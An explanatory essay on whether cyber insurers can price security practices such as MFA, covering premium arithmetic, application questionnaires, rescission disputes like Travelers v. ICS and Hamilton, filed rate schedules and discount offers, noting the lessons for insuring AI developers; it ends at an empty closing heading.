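# Lessons from cyber insurance on whether underwriters can price security practices

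## How cyber insurance works and what pricing a security practice requires

Cyber insurance pays for the losses a firm suffers when its computer systems fail or somebody breaks into them. Insurers began selling it in the late 1990s to firms that had started trading over the internet. *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026), a study for an association of insurance companies, reports that customers worldwide were paying about $16 billion a year for it by 2025, up from less than $1.5 billion in 2013. That is only about 1% of what insurers earn from property and casualty insurance, which covers buildings, vehicles and liability. In North America and Europe, 60–70% of companies with revenues above $1 billion hold a cyber policy, compared with 10–20% of those with revenues between $10 million and $100 million.

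People have hoped that such policies would also make firms more secure for nearly as long as the policies have existed. In 2001 the security writer Bruce Schneier predicted that a firm's premium, the price it pays for a policy, would soon depend on which brand of firewall it had and whether anyone monitored its network. Mauro and Grossman (2025) observe in *Enhancing Cyber Resilience through Insurance*, a history that a cyber insurer paid for, that this has not happened more than two decades later. Whether it could happen depends on how insurers set prices.

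### What a policy covers and who takes part

A typical policy covers two kinds of loss. First-party losses are the policyholder's own, including income lost while systems are down, the cost of restoring data, and sometimes a ransom. Third-party losses arise from harm to others and include the costs of customer lawsuits and regulatory investigations. Most insurers exclude some losses, notably stolen trade secrets. Every policy also has a limit, which is the most the insurer will pay, and usually a deductible, which is the first part of any loss and is paid by the policyholder.

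The applicant normally uses a broker, who takes the application to several insurers and negotiates terms. At each insurer, an underwriter decides whether to cover the applicant, at what price and on what conditions. A very large firm may need more cover than any one insurer will sell, so several insurers each take a layer of the possible loss. According to *A History of Cyber Risk Transfer* (Woods and Wolff, 2024), the retailer Target had put together $100 million of cover this way when hackers breached it in 2013, and other insurers had turned it down when it asked for more.

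Insurers buy insurance of their own from companies called reinsurers. Reinsurance matters more in cyber than in many other lines of insurance because a flaw in widely used software can hit thousands of policyholders in the same week, whereas house fires mostly strike one house at a time. In January 2021, insurers were passing 46% of their cyber premiums on to reinsurers.

### From expected losses to a premium

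Actuaries, the specialists who calculate insurance prices, start from a simple identity. Training slides from the Casualty Actuarial Society (2018), their professional body in this branch of insurance, give it in roughly this form:

premium = expected losses + cost of handling claims + other expenses + profit

Expected losses are in turn the product of two quantities:

expected losses = claim frequency × claim severity

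Frequency is how often policyholders claim, and severity is the average cost of a claim. In an example from *Basic Ratemaking*, a standard textbook (Werner and Modlin, 2016), 7,500 claims with total losses of $18.75 million give a severity of $2,500. An insurer sets next year's premium to cover next year's losses, not to recover last year's, so a security measure affects the price only to the extent that it helps the underwriter predict future claims.

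Suppose, with invented figures, that an insurer covers 1,000 similar firms and expects 20 claims next year at $150,000 each. The frequency is 0.02 claims per firm, so the expected loss is 0.02 × $150,000 = $3,000 per firm. With $2,000 added for expenses and profit, each firm pays $5,000. Now let one applicant have a safeguard that really does halve its chance of a claim. Its expected loss is $1,500, and an insurer that knew this could charge it $3,500 and earn the same profit as before. The discount cannot sensibly exceed $1,500, whatever the safeguard costs the firm. (The firm has other reasons to want the safeguard, of course, since no policy pays for everything that a break-in costs.)

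The loss ratio is claims paid divided by premiums earned, and it shows how the insurer's prices compared with its claims. In the example it is $3,000 / $5,000, or 60%. Published figures often include the cost of handling claims in the numerator, which makes them slightly higher. Insurers typically aim for between 40% and 60%, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025). *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reports that the rating agency AM Best put the American cyber market at 53% for 2025.

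Moral hazard and adverse selection make cyber insurance harder to price. Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss. For example, a firm with ransom cover might put off testing its backups. Adverse selection is the tendency of worse risks to buy more insurance when the insurer cannot tell them from better ones. A firm that knows its servers are vulnerable might buy the largest policy on offer, at the same price a more secure firm would pay. Dingchen Ning of the University of St. Gallen, whose work Pain and Romanosky summarise, studied American policies sold through one large broker between 2019 and 2022. Riskier firms were more likely to buy, as adverse selection predicts, though insurers choosing to take on such firms at higher prices could produce the same pattern. Moral hazard predicts that firms become riskier after buying, but Ning found no sign of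 this.

Both problems would shrink if the insurer could see what its customers do. Trout, who works at a company that underwrites AI risks, lists the usual remedies: deductibles, premiums set for each firm, monitoring, refusing to insure firms that lack certain safeguards, and refusing to pay when a policyholder has broken the terms. Insurance reduces harm overall only if these efforts outweigh the carelessness it encourages.

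### The safeguards in question

Security specialists use the word "control" for a security measure that a firm has in place. The control that comes up most often in cyber insurance is multifactor authentication (MFA), which requires users to log in with a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code from their phone. At least in the simple case, this keeps out a criminal who has bought or guessed the password.

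Patching means installing the fixes that software makers release when someone discovers a flaw. A large firm runs so many programs that it has to decide which flaws to fix first. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) is software on laptops, phones and other devices that looks for signs of an intruder and helps the firm stop an attack before it spreads through the network. Backups are copies of data from which a firm can rebuild its systems after an attack.

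These controls affect different parts of the premium. MFA and patching mainly lower frequency, because they keep attackers out. Backups lower severity, because a firm that can restore its files loses fewer days of business and has less reason to pay a ransom. But they help only against criminals who lock up data, not those who threaten to publish it. EDR can lower both frequency and severity, depending on how early it catches the intruder. An underwriter who wants to give credit for a control therefore has to know which kinds of attack will produce next year's claims.

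### From audits to short forms, and part of the way back

Most accounts begin with Steven Haase, an insurance broker with technology clients, who worked out a policy with a colleague at the insurer AIG. AIG began underwriting it in April 1997. According to Mauro and Grossman, the standard version covered up to $250,000 in legal costs and settlements after a theft of card data. It cost $2,500 a year, or $1,875 if the customer's website passed an audit by the National Computer Security Association. Nobody had the claims data to calculate that 25% discount. Ty Sagalow of AIG later recalled pricing attacks that knock a website offline by analogy with fires, and called the assumption about how the two compared "a complete guess". Insurers and brokers made up for the missing data by inspecting customers' security. Hiscox examined its customers and even their internet providers, and the broker InsureTrust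 sent auditors to test clients' networks and then told the clients how to rebuild them. One insurer estimated in 2000 that the best companies spent up to 30 cents of each premium dollar on helping clients avoid losses. By 2001 J.S. Wurzler, an underwriting firm, was charging users of Microsoft's Windows NT 5–15% more, based on 400 security assessments.

From about 2007 the typical claim was a data breach at a large company, because most American states had by then passed laws requiring firms to tell people when their data had leaked. Claims were few, profits were good and more insurers entered the market. Customers chose the insurers with the shortest forms and the fewest demands, and questionnaires largely replaced audits. Ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, then struck firms of every size. Woods and Wolff report that among the largest American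 cyber insurers, the median loss ratio (claims as a share of premiums) rose from 23.4% in 2018 to 76.9% in 2021, despite steep price rises. AIG's reached 130.6%. Insurers made their questionnaires longer and more technical, and some would no longer cover a firm without MFA and EDR. Prices have since fallen, with eight straight quarters of cuts in the United States up to the spring of 2026.

Woods and Wolff think this episode shows the failure of a business model that judged risk from questionnaires and left incidents to lawyers. Trout instead regards the bad years as an unforeseen side effect of the COVID-19 pandemic and thinks insurers have otherwise priced cyber risk rather well. The timing only partly fits Trout's account, because AIG's loss ratio rose from 36.1% to 55.4% in 2019, before the pandemic. Loss ratios stabilised in 2022, but Woods and Wolff think it is too early to say whether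 stricter security demands caused this or whether the war in Ukraine did, by disrupting the ransomware gangs.

A healthy loss ratio is weak evidence that an insurer rewards good security. The insurer in the invented example could charge all 1,000 firms $5,000 each and pay out exactly 60% of that in claims without ever distinguishing careful firms from careless ones. Its total premium would be right, but no firm could lower its own premium by improving its security.

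### Four conditions for pricing a practice

For a premium to reward a particular practice, four things have to be true at once.

To price a security practice, an insurer must be able to observe it. This is hard because a firm can truthfully report that it has multi-factor authentication (MFA) and still have set it up badly. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that the industry's long questionnaires often miss such details.

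The practice must also predict losses, meaning that firms that follow it have fewer or cheaper claims than otherwise similar firms that do not. A correlation is enough for the insurer to set prices. If well-run firms happen to favour a certain product, an underwriter can profitably give its users a discount even though the product does nothing. But using insurance to improve security requires practices that actually reduce losses, since paying badly run firms to install the same product would prevent no break-ins. Evidence of either correlation or causation takes time to collect. Insurers in the late nineteenth century needed years to discover that fire sprinklers reduced claims and to offer discounts for them, even though inspectors could see whether a building had sprinklers.

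The insurer must also be able to set prices based on what it knows about a firm's security. American state regulators approve the prices of many standard policies, and an insurer that asks more of a customer may lose that customer to a less demanding rival. Schwarcz and Wolff say that most cyber premiums depend on a firm's revenue and industry, so a firm that spends more on security often pays the same premium.

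Finally, the price difference has to be large enough to change what the firm does. Pain and Romanosky give the example of a company that would save $10,000 on its policy by investing $100,000 in security; the saving is unlikely to persuade it. An insurer can instead refuse to cover firms that lack a particular control, so that a firm weighs the cost of the control against the loss of the whole policy rather than a small discount. The insurer still has to be able to see the control and have reason to think it works, and refusing is of little use if another insurer will cover the firm without it.

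Some people want AI developers to pay for better training-time supervision, in which people or other models check and score a model's behaviour during training. They look to cyber insurance because cyber insurers have spent almost thirty years trying to reward costly precautions that they could only partly see. *Operational Agency* (2026) treats that history as an example to follow in tying AI liability premiums to specific safety practices, while Schwarcz and Wolff treat it as a warning.

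## Security questionnaires and what happens when answers are wrong

Cyber insurers learn most of what they know about a firm's controls from a form the firm fills in about itself. In Ning's study of one large broker's clients, as Pain and Romanosky summarise it, a firm's score on a self-assessment helped predict whether it ended up insured. Yet often nobody checks the answers against the firm's actual network until the firm makes a claim.

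### From the broker's email to the signature

The broker usually starts the process by sending the firm either one insurer's application form or the broker's own standard form. At a large company, the finance or risk department tends to collect the answers and pass the technical questions to the chief information security officer (CISO), the executive responsible for protecting the company's systems. The owner of a small firm may answer everything alone, perhaps after checking with whoever manages its computers. A senior officer then signs the form. Some insurers also ask for an attestation, a signed statement that a particular control such as MFA is in place.

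Adriko and Nurse (2024), in *Does Cyber Insurance promote Cyber Security Best Practice?*, collected 68 application forms from Britain, the United States and Australia. Many begin by asking about the applicant's industry, size and finances, then about the personal data it holds, such as card numbers and medical records. Nurse, Axon and colleagues (2020), in *The Data that Drives Cyber Insurance*, held a 90-minute focus group in which 12 insurance professionals in Britain explained how they use such facts. They valued headcount, for example, because it suggests how many computers a firm has and how many people might fall for a deceptive email.

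The security questions come next. The forms that Adriko and Nurse collected contain 26 on average, but several have fewer than five, and one, from the insurer AXIS, has 168.

The underwriter's next step depends largely on the customer's size. For a large company, the underwriter may meet the CISO, read internal reports and sit through a presentation on the company's defences. One member of the focus group thought the findings from such an interview matter at least as much as anything an underwriter can count. Insurers can also visit, commission an audit or run an outside scan, which is an automated check of the parts of the network visible from the internet. Small firms are numerous and pay too little to justify much of this, so the underwriter may have only the form. The form also has to be short, because a small firm may buy elsewhere if it is long. A claims specialist in the group warned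 that "if you don't ask enough questions it comes back to bite you".

A bad answer can end the application. Pain and Romanosky mention an airport that Allianz declined to insure partly because it had no MFA for remote access and managed its backups poorly. Underwriters have less to go on when the answers are reassuring. The focus group wanted to see reports from penetration tests, in which hired hackers try to break into a firm's systems, and to know whether applicants had ever tested their backups, but they usually got neither.

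Once the policy starts, the insurer learns very little until renewal, normally a year later. Customers generally have to report buying another company only if the purchase is above a threshold, which one underwriter put at about 15% of revenue. The same group discussed a university buying a small payment processor, which might be too small a purchase to report even though it would change the university's risk dramatically. At renewal, brokers for some large clients send in a form that covers only whether the business has changed or had any claims.

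### What the forms leave out

*Mapping the coverage of security controls in cyber insurance proposal forms* (Woods, Agrafiotis and colleagues, 2017) compared 24 British and American forms with two published lists of good security practice. Questions about protection against malicious software appeared in 23 forms, questions about legal compliance in 22 and questions about backups in 19. No form had a question about whether the firm keeps an inventory of its devices and software, although inventories come first on one of the lists, published by the Center for Internet Security. A firm is unlikely to patch a server it has forgotten about. Only one form mentioned administrative privileges (the power to change anything on a system), and only for social media accounts.

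A yes to a question about backups can mean little. Fourteen forms included a question on whether the firm backs up its systems every week, but only five had one on whether it practises restoring data from the copies. None included a question on whether the firm keeps a copy of key systems that is not always accessible from its own computers. Ransomware makes this last question the most important, because an intruder who can lock a firm's files can often lock any copies connected to the same network.

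Woods and colleagues offer explanations more favorable to insurers. Insurers may concentrate on controls that reduce the losses they cover, and underwriters may raise technical matters in interviews, which the researchers could not observe. Adriko and Nurse compared newer forms with Cyber Essentials, a short list of basic controls backed by the British government. They found that 84% of the forms covered firewalls, which filter traffic between a network and the internet, but only 60% covered user access control, which governs who can log in to what. A single relevant question counted as full coverage, so these figures overstate how thoroughly the forms address each control. On the other hand, more than half of the forms predate 2020 and the ransomware losses that led insurers to lengthen their forms.

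Longer forms would not solve everything. A member of the focus group described a firm that can truthfully tick the box for automated security training while its staff fail more of the practice phishing emails each time.

### One question and seven networks

Many cyber insurers now ask questions like "Do you require MFA for remote access?" A careful and honest person could answer yes for any of the networks below.

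| State of the network | What an attacker could still get into |
|---|---|
| Everyone, including suppliers, needs a physical security key for every route in from outside | Very little with a stolen password |
| The virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection into the office network, requires a code, but email on the web does not | Staff email, including messages for resetting other passwords |
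| Employees need a code, but the outside IT company logs in with a password alone | Everything the IT company looks after |
| Company policy requires a code from everyone, but the IT team has exempted a few directors | The directors' accounts |
| The firewall requires a code, but the servers behind it do not | The servers, if the attacker finds another way past the firewall |
| Every account needs a code, which arrives by text message | Any account whose owner types the code into a fake login page |
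| Every route required a code on the day the officer signed, but the firm has since bought a smaller company | Whatever the smaller company left open |

Hinton (2026), in *Insurers Made MFA Standard. Now They Need To Ask Which Kind*, describes a manufacturer that required MFA on every account and accepted codes sent by text message. An attacker got between the chief financial officer and the real login page, captured the details needed to log in, took over the account and arranged fraudulent transfers. The firm lost £150,000. Travelers, the insurer that reported the case, also blamed the lack of a separate check on payments, such as a phone call to confirm them.

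According to Hinton, between 90% and 100% of the organisations that use the broker Marsh's application tool now say they have MFA. Because almost everyone says yes, an underwriter cannot use the answer to work out which of the seven networks an applicant has. Insurers could distinguish them by asking about suppliers, exemptions, email and the type of code, but they have a commercial reason to keep the form short. In a 2015 survey that Woods and colleagues cite, the effort of applying was the second-largest obstacle to selling cyber insurance.

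### Misunderstanding, optimism and lying

Some wrong answers come from a badly written question. Nurse and colleagues give the example of a form that makes applicants tick yes or no to performing penetration tests "on a quarterly basis". A firm that tests every month may feel obliged to tick no, and so look more careless than one that tests quarterly. Misunderstandings can also make a firm look more secure than it is, as when an owner who has never heard of MFA takes it to mean a strong password.

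Optimistic answers are harder to prevent through questionnaire design. The person answering is often responsible for the control, and may count a project due to finish next month as already finished. One participant in the focus group also expected CISOs to resist sharing figures on how well their controls work, because poor figures would make them look bad to the insurer.

Then there are applicants who know that a control is missing and write yes anyway, because they want the policy or the lower price.

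An investigator who later finds a server without MFA may not be able to tell whether the business owner misunderstood the question, was too optimistic, or lied, because the answer on the form looks the same in each case. These problems need different remedies. Better wording would help owners who misunderstood but would not stop those who lied. Asking for evidence, such as a screenshot of the settings or a list of exempt accounts, would catch many overly optimistic answers. The threat of a penalty works only on people who know or suspect that their answer is wrong.

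### What the law lets an insurer do

An insurer learns much more about a customer after an attack. Claims staff can compare the security questionnaire with the firm's actual practices, and the specialists who deal with the attack describe the network in detail. One claims specialist told Nurse and colleagues that the two priorities at this stage are to estimate the cost and to find out enough to confirm or deny cover as early as possible.

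In the United States, state law sets most of the rules on wrong answers. An insurer can generally rescind a policy, which means cancelling it from its start, if the applicant misstated something material. A fact is material if knowing it would have changed the insurer's decision to offer the policy or the terms it offered. In Illinois a material misstatement can be enough even without an intent to deceive, which Louisiana requires. An insurer that rescinds a policy normally returns the premium and owes nothing on any claim.

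An insurer can discover a wrong answer after the customer files a claim and still rescind the policy. Simpson Thacher's *Insurer Entitled to Rescission of Policy Based on Material Misrepresentations* (2025) describes an Illinois dispute between the insurer Berkley and Call One, which wanted Berkley to pay for a lawsuit and its settlement. After Call One sued Berkley, Berkley first tried to get the case dismissed on other grounds and only then asked for rescission. The court still allowed it because of misstatements in Call One's renewal application.

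British law used to be at least as harsh. The Insurance Act 2015, which covers business policies agreed since August 2016, instead ties the remedy to the applicant's fault and to what the insurer would have done had it known the truth. If the insurer can show that a misstatement was deliberate or reckless, it can treat the policy as void, refuse all claims and keep the premium. For any other misstatement, it can treat the policy as void only if it would have refused to sell one at all, and it must then give the premium back. An insurer that would have sold the policy with an extra condition can act as though the condition had been there from the start. And one that would simply have charged more can reduce its payment in proportion:

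payment = claim × (premium charged / premium the insurer would have charged)

Suppose that a firm in the earlier invented example wrongly but innocently reports having the safeguard that halves claims, pays a premium of $3,500 instead of $5,000, and suffers a $150,000 loss. The insurer pays 3,500/5,000, or 70%, of the loss, which is $105,000. Since the firm still has a 2% chance of a claim each year, its expected payout is 0.02 × $105,000 = $2,100 a year, or 60% of its premium. A firm that admits to lacking the safeguard and pays $5,000 can also expect 60% of its premium back. So the rule neither punishes nor rewards the mistake, provided that the insurer catches every one. If it catches only some, firms that wrongly report the safeguard get more for their premiums on average than firms that admit to lacking it. The formula also matters less for MFA than for most controls, since an insurer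 that requires MFA from everyone can argue that it would have refused to cover the firm.

An insurer can avoid most arguments about what each party meant by writing the security control into the policy and excluding losses caused by its absence. The insurer then has to prove only that the control was missing and that its absence caused the loss.

### Three disputes

Cottage Health, a group of hospitals in California, left about 32,500 patients' records open to anyone on the internet for several weeks in late 2013. Patients sued, and the case settled for $4.125 million. Cottage's insurer, Columbia Casualty, paid but reserved the right to recover the money, and in May 2015 it sued in federal court to get it back. According to the complaint, Cottage had answered yes on its application when asked whether it checked for patches every week and installed them within 30 days, and whether it replaced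 the default settings on its systems. Columbia alleged that Cottage did neither. It based its claim partly on misstatements in the application and partly on an exclusion for any failure to keep up the controls described there. The exclusion made each answer a promise for the whole year. In July 2015 the court dismissed the suit without deciding whether the answers were false, because the policy required the two sides to try mediation first.

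The best-known dispute about MFA was between Travelers and International Control Services (ICS), which Taft's *Cyber Insurers Look To Rescind Policies After Large Claims* describes as an Illinois electronics manufacturer with 150 employees. ICS applied to Travelers in March 2022, and its president signed both the application and an MFA attestation. Travelers issued a policy with a $1 million limit in April, and criminals hit ICS with ransomware in May. It was apparently the company's second such attack in two years (Reed Smith, 2022). Travelers then found that ICS used MFA to protect its firewall but not its server or other systems, according to the law firm Browne Jacobson.

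Travelers sued on July 6. It told the court that it would never have issued the policy had it known, and that it should not have to cover any claim from ICS, including for the May attack (Carrier Management, 2022). By late August, ICS had settled, and both sides asked the court to declare the policy "null and void, from its inception", with no cover for any past, present or future claim (Insurance Journal, 2022). No judge therefore ruled on whether ICS's president had lied, misread the question or trusted somebody else's word. Under Illinois law the difference might not have mattered. A technician could presumably have found the unprotected server in April as easily as investigators did after the attack.

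The City of Hamilton, Ontario, had its claim denied even though no false answer was reported. On February 25, 2024, attackers got in through an internet-facing server, disabled about 80% of the city's network and demanded about C$18.5 million. The city refused to pay. By July 2025 it had spent C$18.3 million on response and recovery, including more than C$14 million on outside experts. Its insurer paid nothing because the policy excluded losses whose root cause was the absence of MFA, which the city had not finished introducing. An outside review found that the denial was consistent with the policy, according to CP24's *Hamilton taxpayers on the hook for full $18.3M cyberattack repair bill* (2025). The city then did not pursue further legal action, according to Global News' *Ontario city facing full $18.3M cyberattack bill after insurer denies claim* (2025).

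The refusal probably cost Hamilton less than the headlines suggest. The local broadcaster CHCH puts the denied claim at $5 million, so taxpayers would have paid most of the bill even if the insurer had paid the claim.

### Whether the threat of refusal keeps answers honest

An insurer might argue that it doesn't need to inspect firms in advance, because a firm that could lose its whole policy over a false answer will take care to get the answers right. The ICS case did at least publicise that risk. H-ISAC's *Hacking Health Care* (2022), a bulletin for healthcare organisations, presented the case as a reason to be wary when applying for insurance, and law firms sent alerts about it to their clients. An officer who has read one of these may well ask the IT department a few more questions before signing.

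Hamilton doesn't fit this argument well. Staff told councillors that the insurer had sought MFA in late 2022, more than a year before the attack, and one councillor complained that the city knew in 2023 that it did not meet the policy's terms. The threat was in writing and millions of dollars were at stake, but the work remained unfinished. Councillors said staff had not told them. This is only one city, and a private company might have moved faster, but the case suggests that the people who understand a policy's terms may not be the ones who can find the money to meet them.

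Firms also have less incentive to answer honestly than it seems. A strict insurer will turn away a firm that admits to having no MFA. If the firm falsely claims to have it and a US insurer later rescinds the policy, the worst that usually happens is that the firm loses its coverage and gets its premium back, which leaves it roughly where an honest answer would have. The lie may also go undiscovered, because the firm may never be attacked or the insurer may never check. A firm that lies does risk legal fees and a fraud charge, and because it thinks it is insured, it may not install MFA or look for a less demanding insurer. But a firm that expects no attack will not give these risks much weight.

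Refusals are also fairly rare. The broker Willis Towers Watson analysed 4,650 cyber claims from more than 90 countries, and Pain and Romanosky report that 92% of the potential losses customers reported fell within their cover. For comparison, insurers in Britain paid more than 90% of motor claims, around 70% of claims on home buildings and contents, and a little over half of legal insurance claims. The comparison is loose, because a loss within a policy's cover can still be smaller than the deductible or larger than the limit. The figure also doesn't show how many of the other 8% failed because of a wrong answer rather than, for example, because the policy never covered that type of loss.

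Even so, it gives a rough upper limit on the threat. Suppose that 2% of firms claim each year, as in the invented example, and that insurers refused all of the remaining 8% of claims because of false answers. Then 0.02 × 0.08 = 0.0016 of all firms, or one in 625, would have a claim refused for that reason each year. If a fifth of firms had given false answers and were as likely to claim as the rest, each of them would face a yearly risk of one in 125.

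Insurers could refuse claims more often, but then their policies would be worth less. Firms buy cover partly because they know they make mistakes, and attackers exploit mistakes like a forgotten server. Rescission is especially blunt because it removes cover for all claims, including those unrelated to the wrong answer. Pain and Romanosky cite a World Economic Forum survey in which only 35% of small organisations were confident that their cyber insurance would adequately cover their losses. They warn that demand will suffer if customers come to see payouts as unreliable.

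Checking answers only after a loss also leaves most wrong ones in place. Of the invented insurer's 1,000 customers, 20 claim in a year, and nobody has a reason to examine the other 980 forms. These errors reduce what honest firms can gain from a safeguard. Suppose that a fifth of the firms reporting the safeguard do not have it, so their expected loss is $3,000 instead of $1,500. The average expected loss among all the firms that report it is then 0.8 × $1,500 + 0.2 × $3,000 = $1,800. An insurer that cannot distinguish between these firms can offer them a discount of at most $1,200, even though the safeguard reduces an honest firm's expected loss by $1,500.

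## How security answers enter the premium

Once an underwriter has accepted a firm's answers, somebody has to turn them into a price. Insurers commonly do this with a rating schedule, a set of tables that gives a number for each relevant fact about the applicant. The underwriter looks up a base rate, usually by the firm's revenue or assets, and multiplies it by a factor for everything else that counts:

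premium = base rate × industry factor × limit factor × deductible factor × security factors

A factor of 1 leaves the price alone, 0.90 takes 10% off and 1.20 adds 20%.

Outsiders can read many American rate schedules because insurers that sell standard policies have to file their schedules with state regulators. State laws forbid rates that are "excessive, inadequate, or unfairly discriminatory", so an insurer that charges two firms differently should be able to point to a difference in risk. For *Content analysis of cyber insurance policies* (2019), Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues collected 235 sets of filings from New York, Pennsylvania and California from 2007 to 2017, and found 69 distinct rate schedules in them.

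### A premium built from the tables

In slides of the same title, Romanosky and colleagues reproduce some of the filed tables. One gives a base rate of $5,000 for firms with assets of up to $100 million and $7,000 for those with $100–250 million, rising to $45,000 for a firm with $100 billion. These rates are for a $1 million limit. A $5 million limit multiplies the price by 2.987 and a $10 million limit by 4.786. Accountants and builders get an industry factor of 0.85, while universities and healthcare companies get 1.20.

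One security factor, from a Californian insurer, depends on the firm's answers to two questions: whether it maintains an information security policy, and whether it reviews that policy at least once a year. The underwriter chooses a factor between 0.80 and 0.90 if both answers are yes, between 0.95 and 1.05 if only one is, and between 1.10 and 1.20 if neither is.

Suppose a healthcare company with $150 million in assets wants a $5 million limit. If all these tables belonged to one schedule, its premium before any security factor would be $7,000 × 2.987 × 1.20 = $25,091. The most generous factor for two yeses would lower this to $20,073, and the harshest factor for two noes would raise it to $30,109. That $10,036 difference is slightly larger than the one between the lowest-priced and highest-priced industries. Yet a firm could change both answers from no to yes by writing a document in an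 afternoon and rereading it every year, without changing anything on its network. Underwriters also have discretion over the factor, so two of them using the same table could quote a firm with two yeses prices $2,500 apart.

A real schedule can have many more factors. The formula in one Californian filing has separate factors for security infrastructure, governance, payment card controls and claims history, among others, and the underwriter multiplies them all together. Four factors of 0.80 would cut a premium by 59%, while four of 1.20 would roughly double it. Multiplying makes sense if each control reduces claims independently of the others. But a well-run firm tends to give good answers throughout, and if its good management is what prevents the claims, the underwriter has credited it four times for the same thing.

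### What insurers filed, and where the numbers came from

Of the 69 schedules, 39 used answers to security questions. Another 11 started from a base rate and adjusted it only for ordinary factors such as industry, limit and past claims. The remaining 19 used a flat rate, although four of these sorted customers into broad hazard groups.

Flat rates were mostly for small businesses. In one example, the insurer assumed that 0.20% of customers would suffer a computer attack each year and that an attack would cost $49,800, so the expected loss per customer was $99.60. It kept 35% of the premium for expenses and profit, so it charged every customer $99.60 / 0.65 = $153, regardless of their security.

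The 39 schedules with security questions are the best evidence that insurers can, at least on paper, base prices on security practices. They seem to conflict slightly with Schwarcz and Wolff's statement that most cyber premiums depend on revenue and industry, but both could be right. A filing sets out what an underwriter may charge, and an underwriter who is short of time or keen to win the business may give almost everyone a similar factor. The count also gives a schedule with ten customers the same weight as one with ten thousand, and it leaves out surplus lines, the part of the American market where insurers do not have to file their prices.

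Insurers had little evidence for the numbers in their tables. Romanosky and colleagues found 56 filings in which the insurer explained its prices to the regulator. Some insurers took frequencies and costs from published surveys, including one from 2003. Others appeared to guess, relied on their underwriters' judgement or copied competitors. One borrowed its loss trend from fiduciary liability insurance, which covers people who mismanage pension plans and the like. Another could not use its own claims because it had had none in three years.

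Prices are weaker evidence about cyber risk when insurers copy them from each other. *The County Fair Cyber Loss Distribution* infers losses from 6,828 prices in the filings of 26 insurers, by working out what losses would justify those prices. If some of the insurers copied each other, the prices reflect fewer than 26 independent judgments of the risk.

By 2024 some insurers were basing prices on their own claims data. At-Bay, which combines insurance with security services, charged firms less if they used an email service such as Google Workspace and more if they ran email on their own premises, because Google users had filed fewer claims, according to Dark Reading's *Cyber Insurance* (2024). It also considered the type of VPN they used. An insurer can check which email service a firm uses far more easily than whether it practises restoring backups.

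### Discounts, and the figure of 25%

An insurer can reward firms for having a security control by charging them less, offering them better terms, or refusing to cover firms without it. *Cyber insurance unpacked* (Currat, Perry and Yong, 2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, describes all three as ways for insurers to raise their customers' security. Discounts get the most publicity, and reports of them often give the same figure. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), for example, states that cyber insurers routinely offer discounts of up to 25%.

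They cite three sources, none of which shows that discounts of this size are routine. *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (Panda, Woods and colleagues, 2019), drawing on American filings and interviews with insurance professionals in Sweden, says that a discount can be as large as 25% of the premium. But it gives this as a maximum and adds that individual underwriters decide the amount case by case. Romanosky and colleagues' study of filings shows that security factors exist and that a firm with several good answers could in principle save more than 25%, but it doesn't show how many firms do.

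The remaining source is an offer from Coalition, which sells both cyber policies and security services. Coalition announced the offer in early 2024, as Business Insurance's *Coalition to offer premium credits for cyber control use* (2024) reported. It gives a maximum credit of only 12.5% for managed detection and response (MDR), in which outside specialists watch a firm's EDR software around the clock and act on its alerts. An American firm qualifies only if it buys a surplus-lines policy and an underwriter approves. Coalition's own MDR service is one of three it names as eligible, so the credit also helps it sell a second product.

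Other discount offers range from 8% to 33%. According to *Unlocking cyber insurance savings to fund MDR*, an advertisement by the security company Sophos, the insurer Cowbell takes 12% off for British firms that use Sophos's MDR service, and Cysurance takes 33% off in Australia. SecurityScorecard's *Secure More, Pay Less* promises "up to 25%" without naming an insurer. AIG set its 1997 discount of 25% without claims data, so it is not a reliable guide either.

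Larger discounts also give firms more reason to lie. Panda and colleagues, who found that eight of nine British underwriters used self-reported forms and only three used external audits, built a model of this problem. In it, a firm that lacks a control can claim the discount anyway, and the insurer decides whether to pay for an audit after a breach. If the audit exposes the lie, the firm bears the whole loss. For a firm that cares only about its average costs, lying pays whenever

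discount > chance of a breach × chance of an audit × loss

In the earlier invented example, the insurer could offer a $1,500 discount for a safeguard, and firms without it had a 2% chance of a $150,000 loss. The insurer would have to audit at least half of the claims from firms that took the discount, since 0.02 × 0.5 × $150,000 = $1,500. Because the model's firms dislike risk, somewhat fewer audits might be enough. A $300 discount would require auditing only a tenth of those claims, but it would give honest firms less reason to buy the safeguard.

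### Better terms

A firm with good controls may get a lower deductible, a higher limit or fewer exclusions instead of a lower price. Currat and colleagues give the example of firms that depend on outside technology suppliers. A firm that can show it checks their security may get broader cover or a lower deductible, while the policy of one that cannot may exclude losses caused by a key supplier.

Deductibles are the easiest of these terms to adjust. Corvus Insurance (2023) offered a 25% lower deductible to customers who used its security tools. *How Vanishing Retention Rewards Security-Conscious Policyholders* (Coletti, 2025) describes how Coalition goes further, cutting the deductible by 25% after one year without a claim, by 50% after two and by 100% after three. To qualify, a customer must fix critical flaws within 30 days of a warning, keep its contact details current and complete a ransomware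 questionnaire.

Such offers cost the insurer little. If a firm has a $10,000 deductible and a 1.54% chance of a claim each year, abolishing the deductible saves it about $154 a year on average, and a 25% cut saves it less than $40. The requirement to avoid claims also does little to separate careful firms from careless ones. A firm with a 1.54% annual risk has a 95% chance of going three years without a claim, and a firm with twice that risk still has a 91% chance. If the offer improves security, the 30-day deadline for fixing flaws is probably the reason.

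Sub-limits can matter more. A sub-limit caps what the insurer will pay for one type of loss, so a policy with a $1 million limit might pay only $100,000 after a ransomware attack. Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026) reports that ransomware claims among Coalition's customers cost $262,000 on average in 2025 and hit 0.32% of policies. On these figures, a $100,000 sub-limit would leave a victim with an average loss to pay $162,000, and would remove cover worth at least $520 a year.

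An insurer that imposes a ransomware sub-limit on firms with poor backups doesn't need to know exactly how much backups reduce claims, because the firm bears more of the loss if its backups fail. But a manager comparing quotes may look mainly at the price and overlook the sub-limit. In a survey cited by the Geneva Association, a group of insurers, 32.5% of respondents did not know of any free risk management services in their own cyber policy, and some of them probably don't know about their sub-limits either.

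### What MFA is worth in a premium

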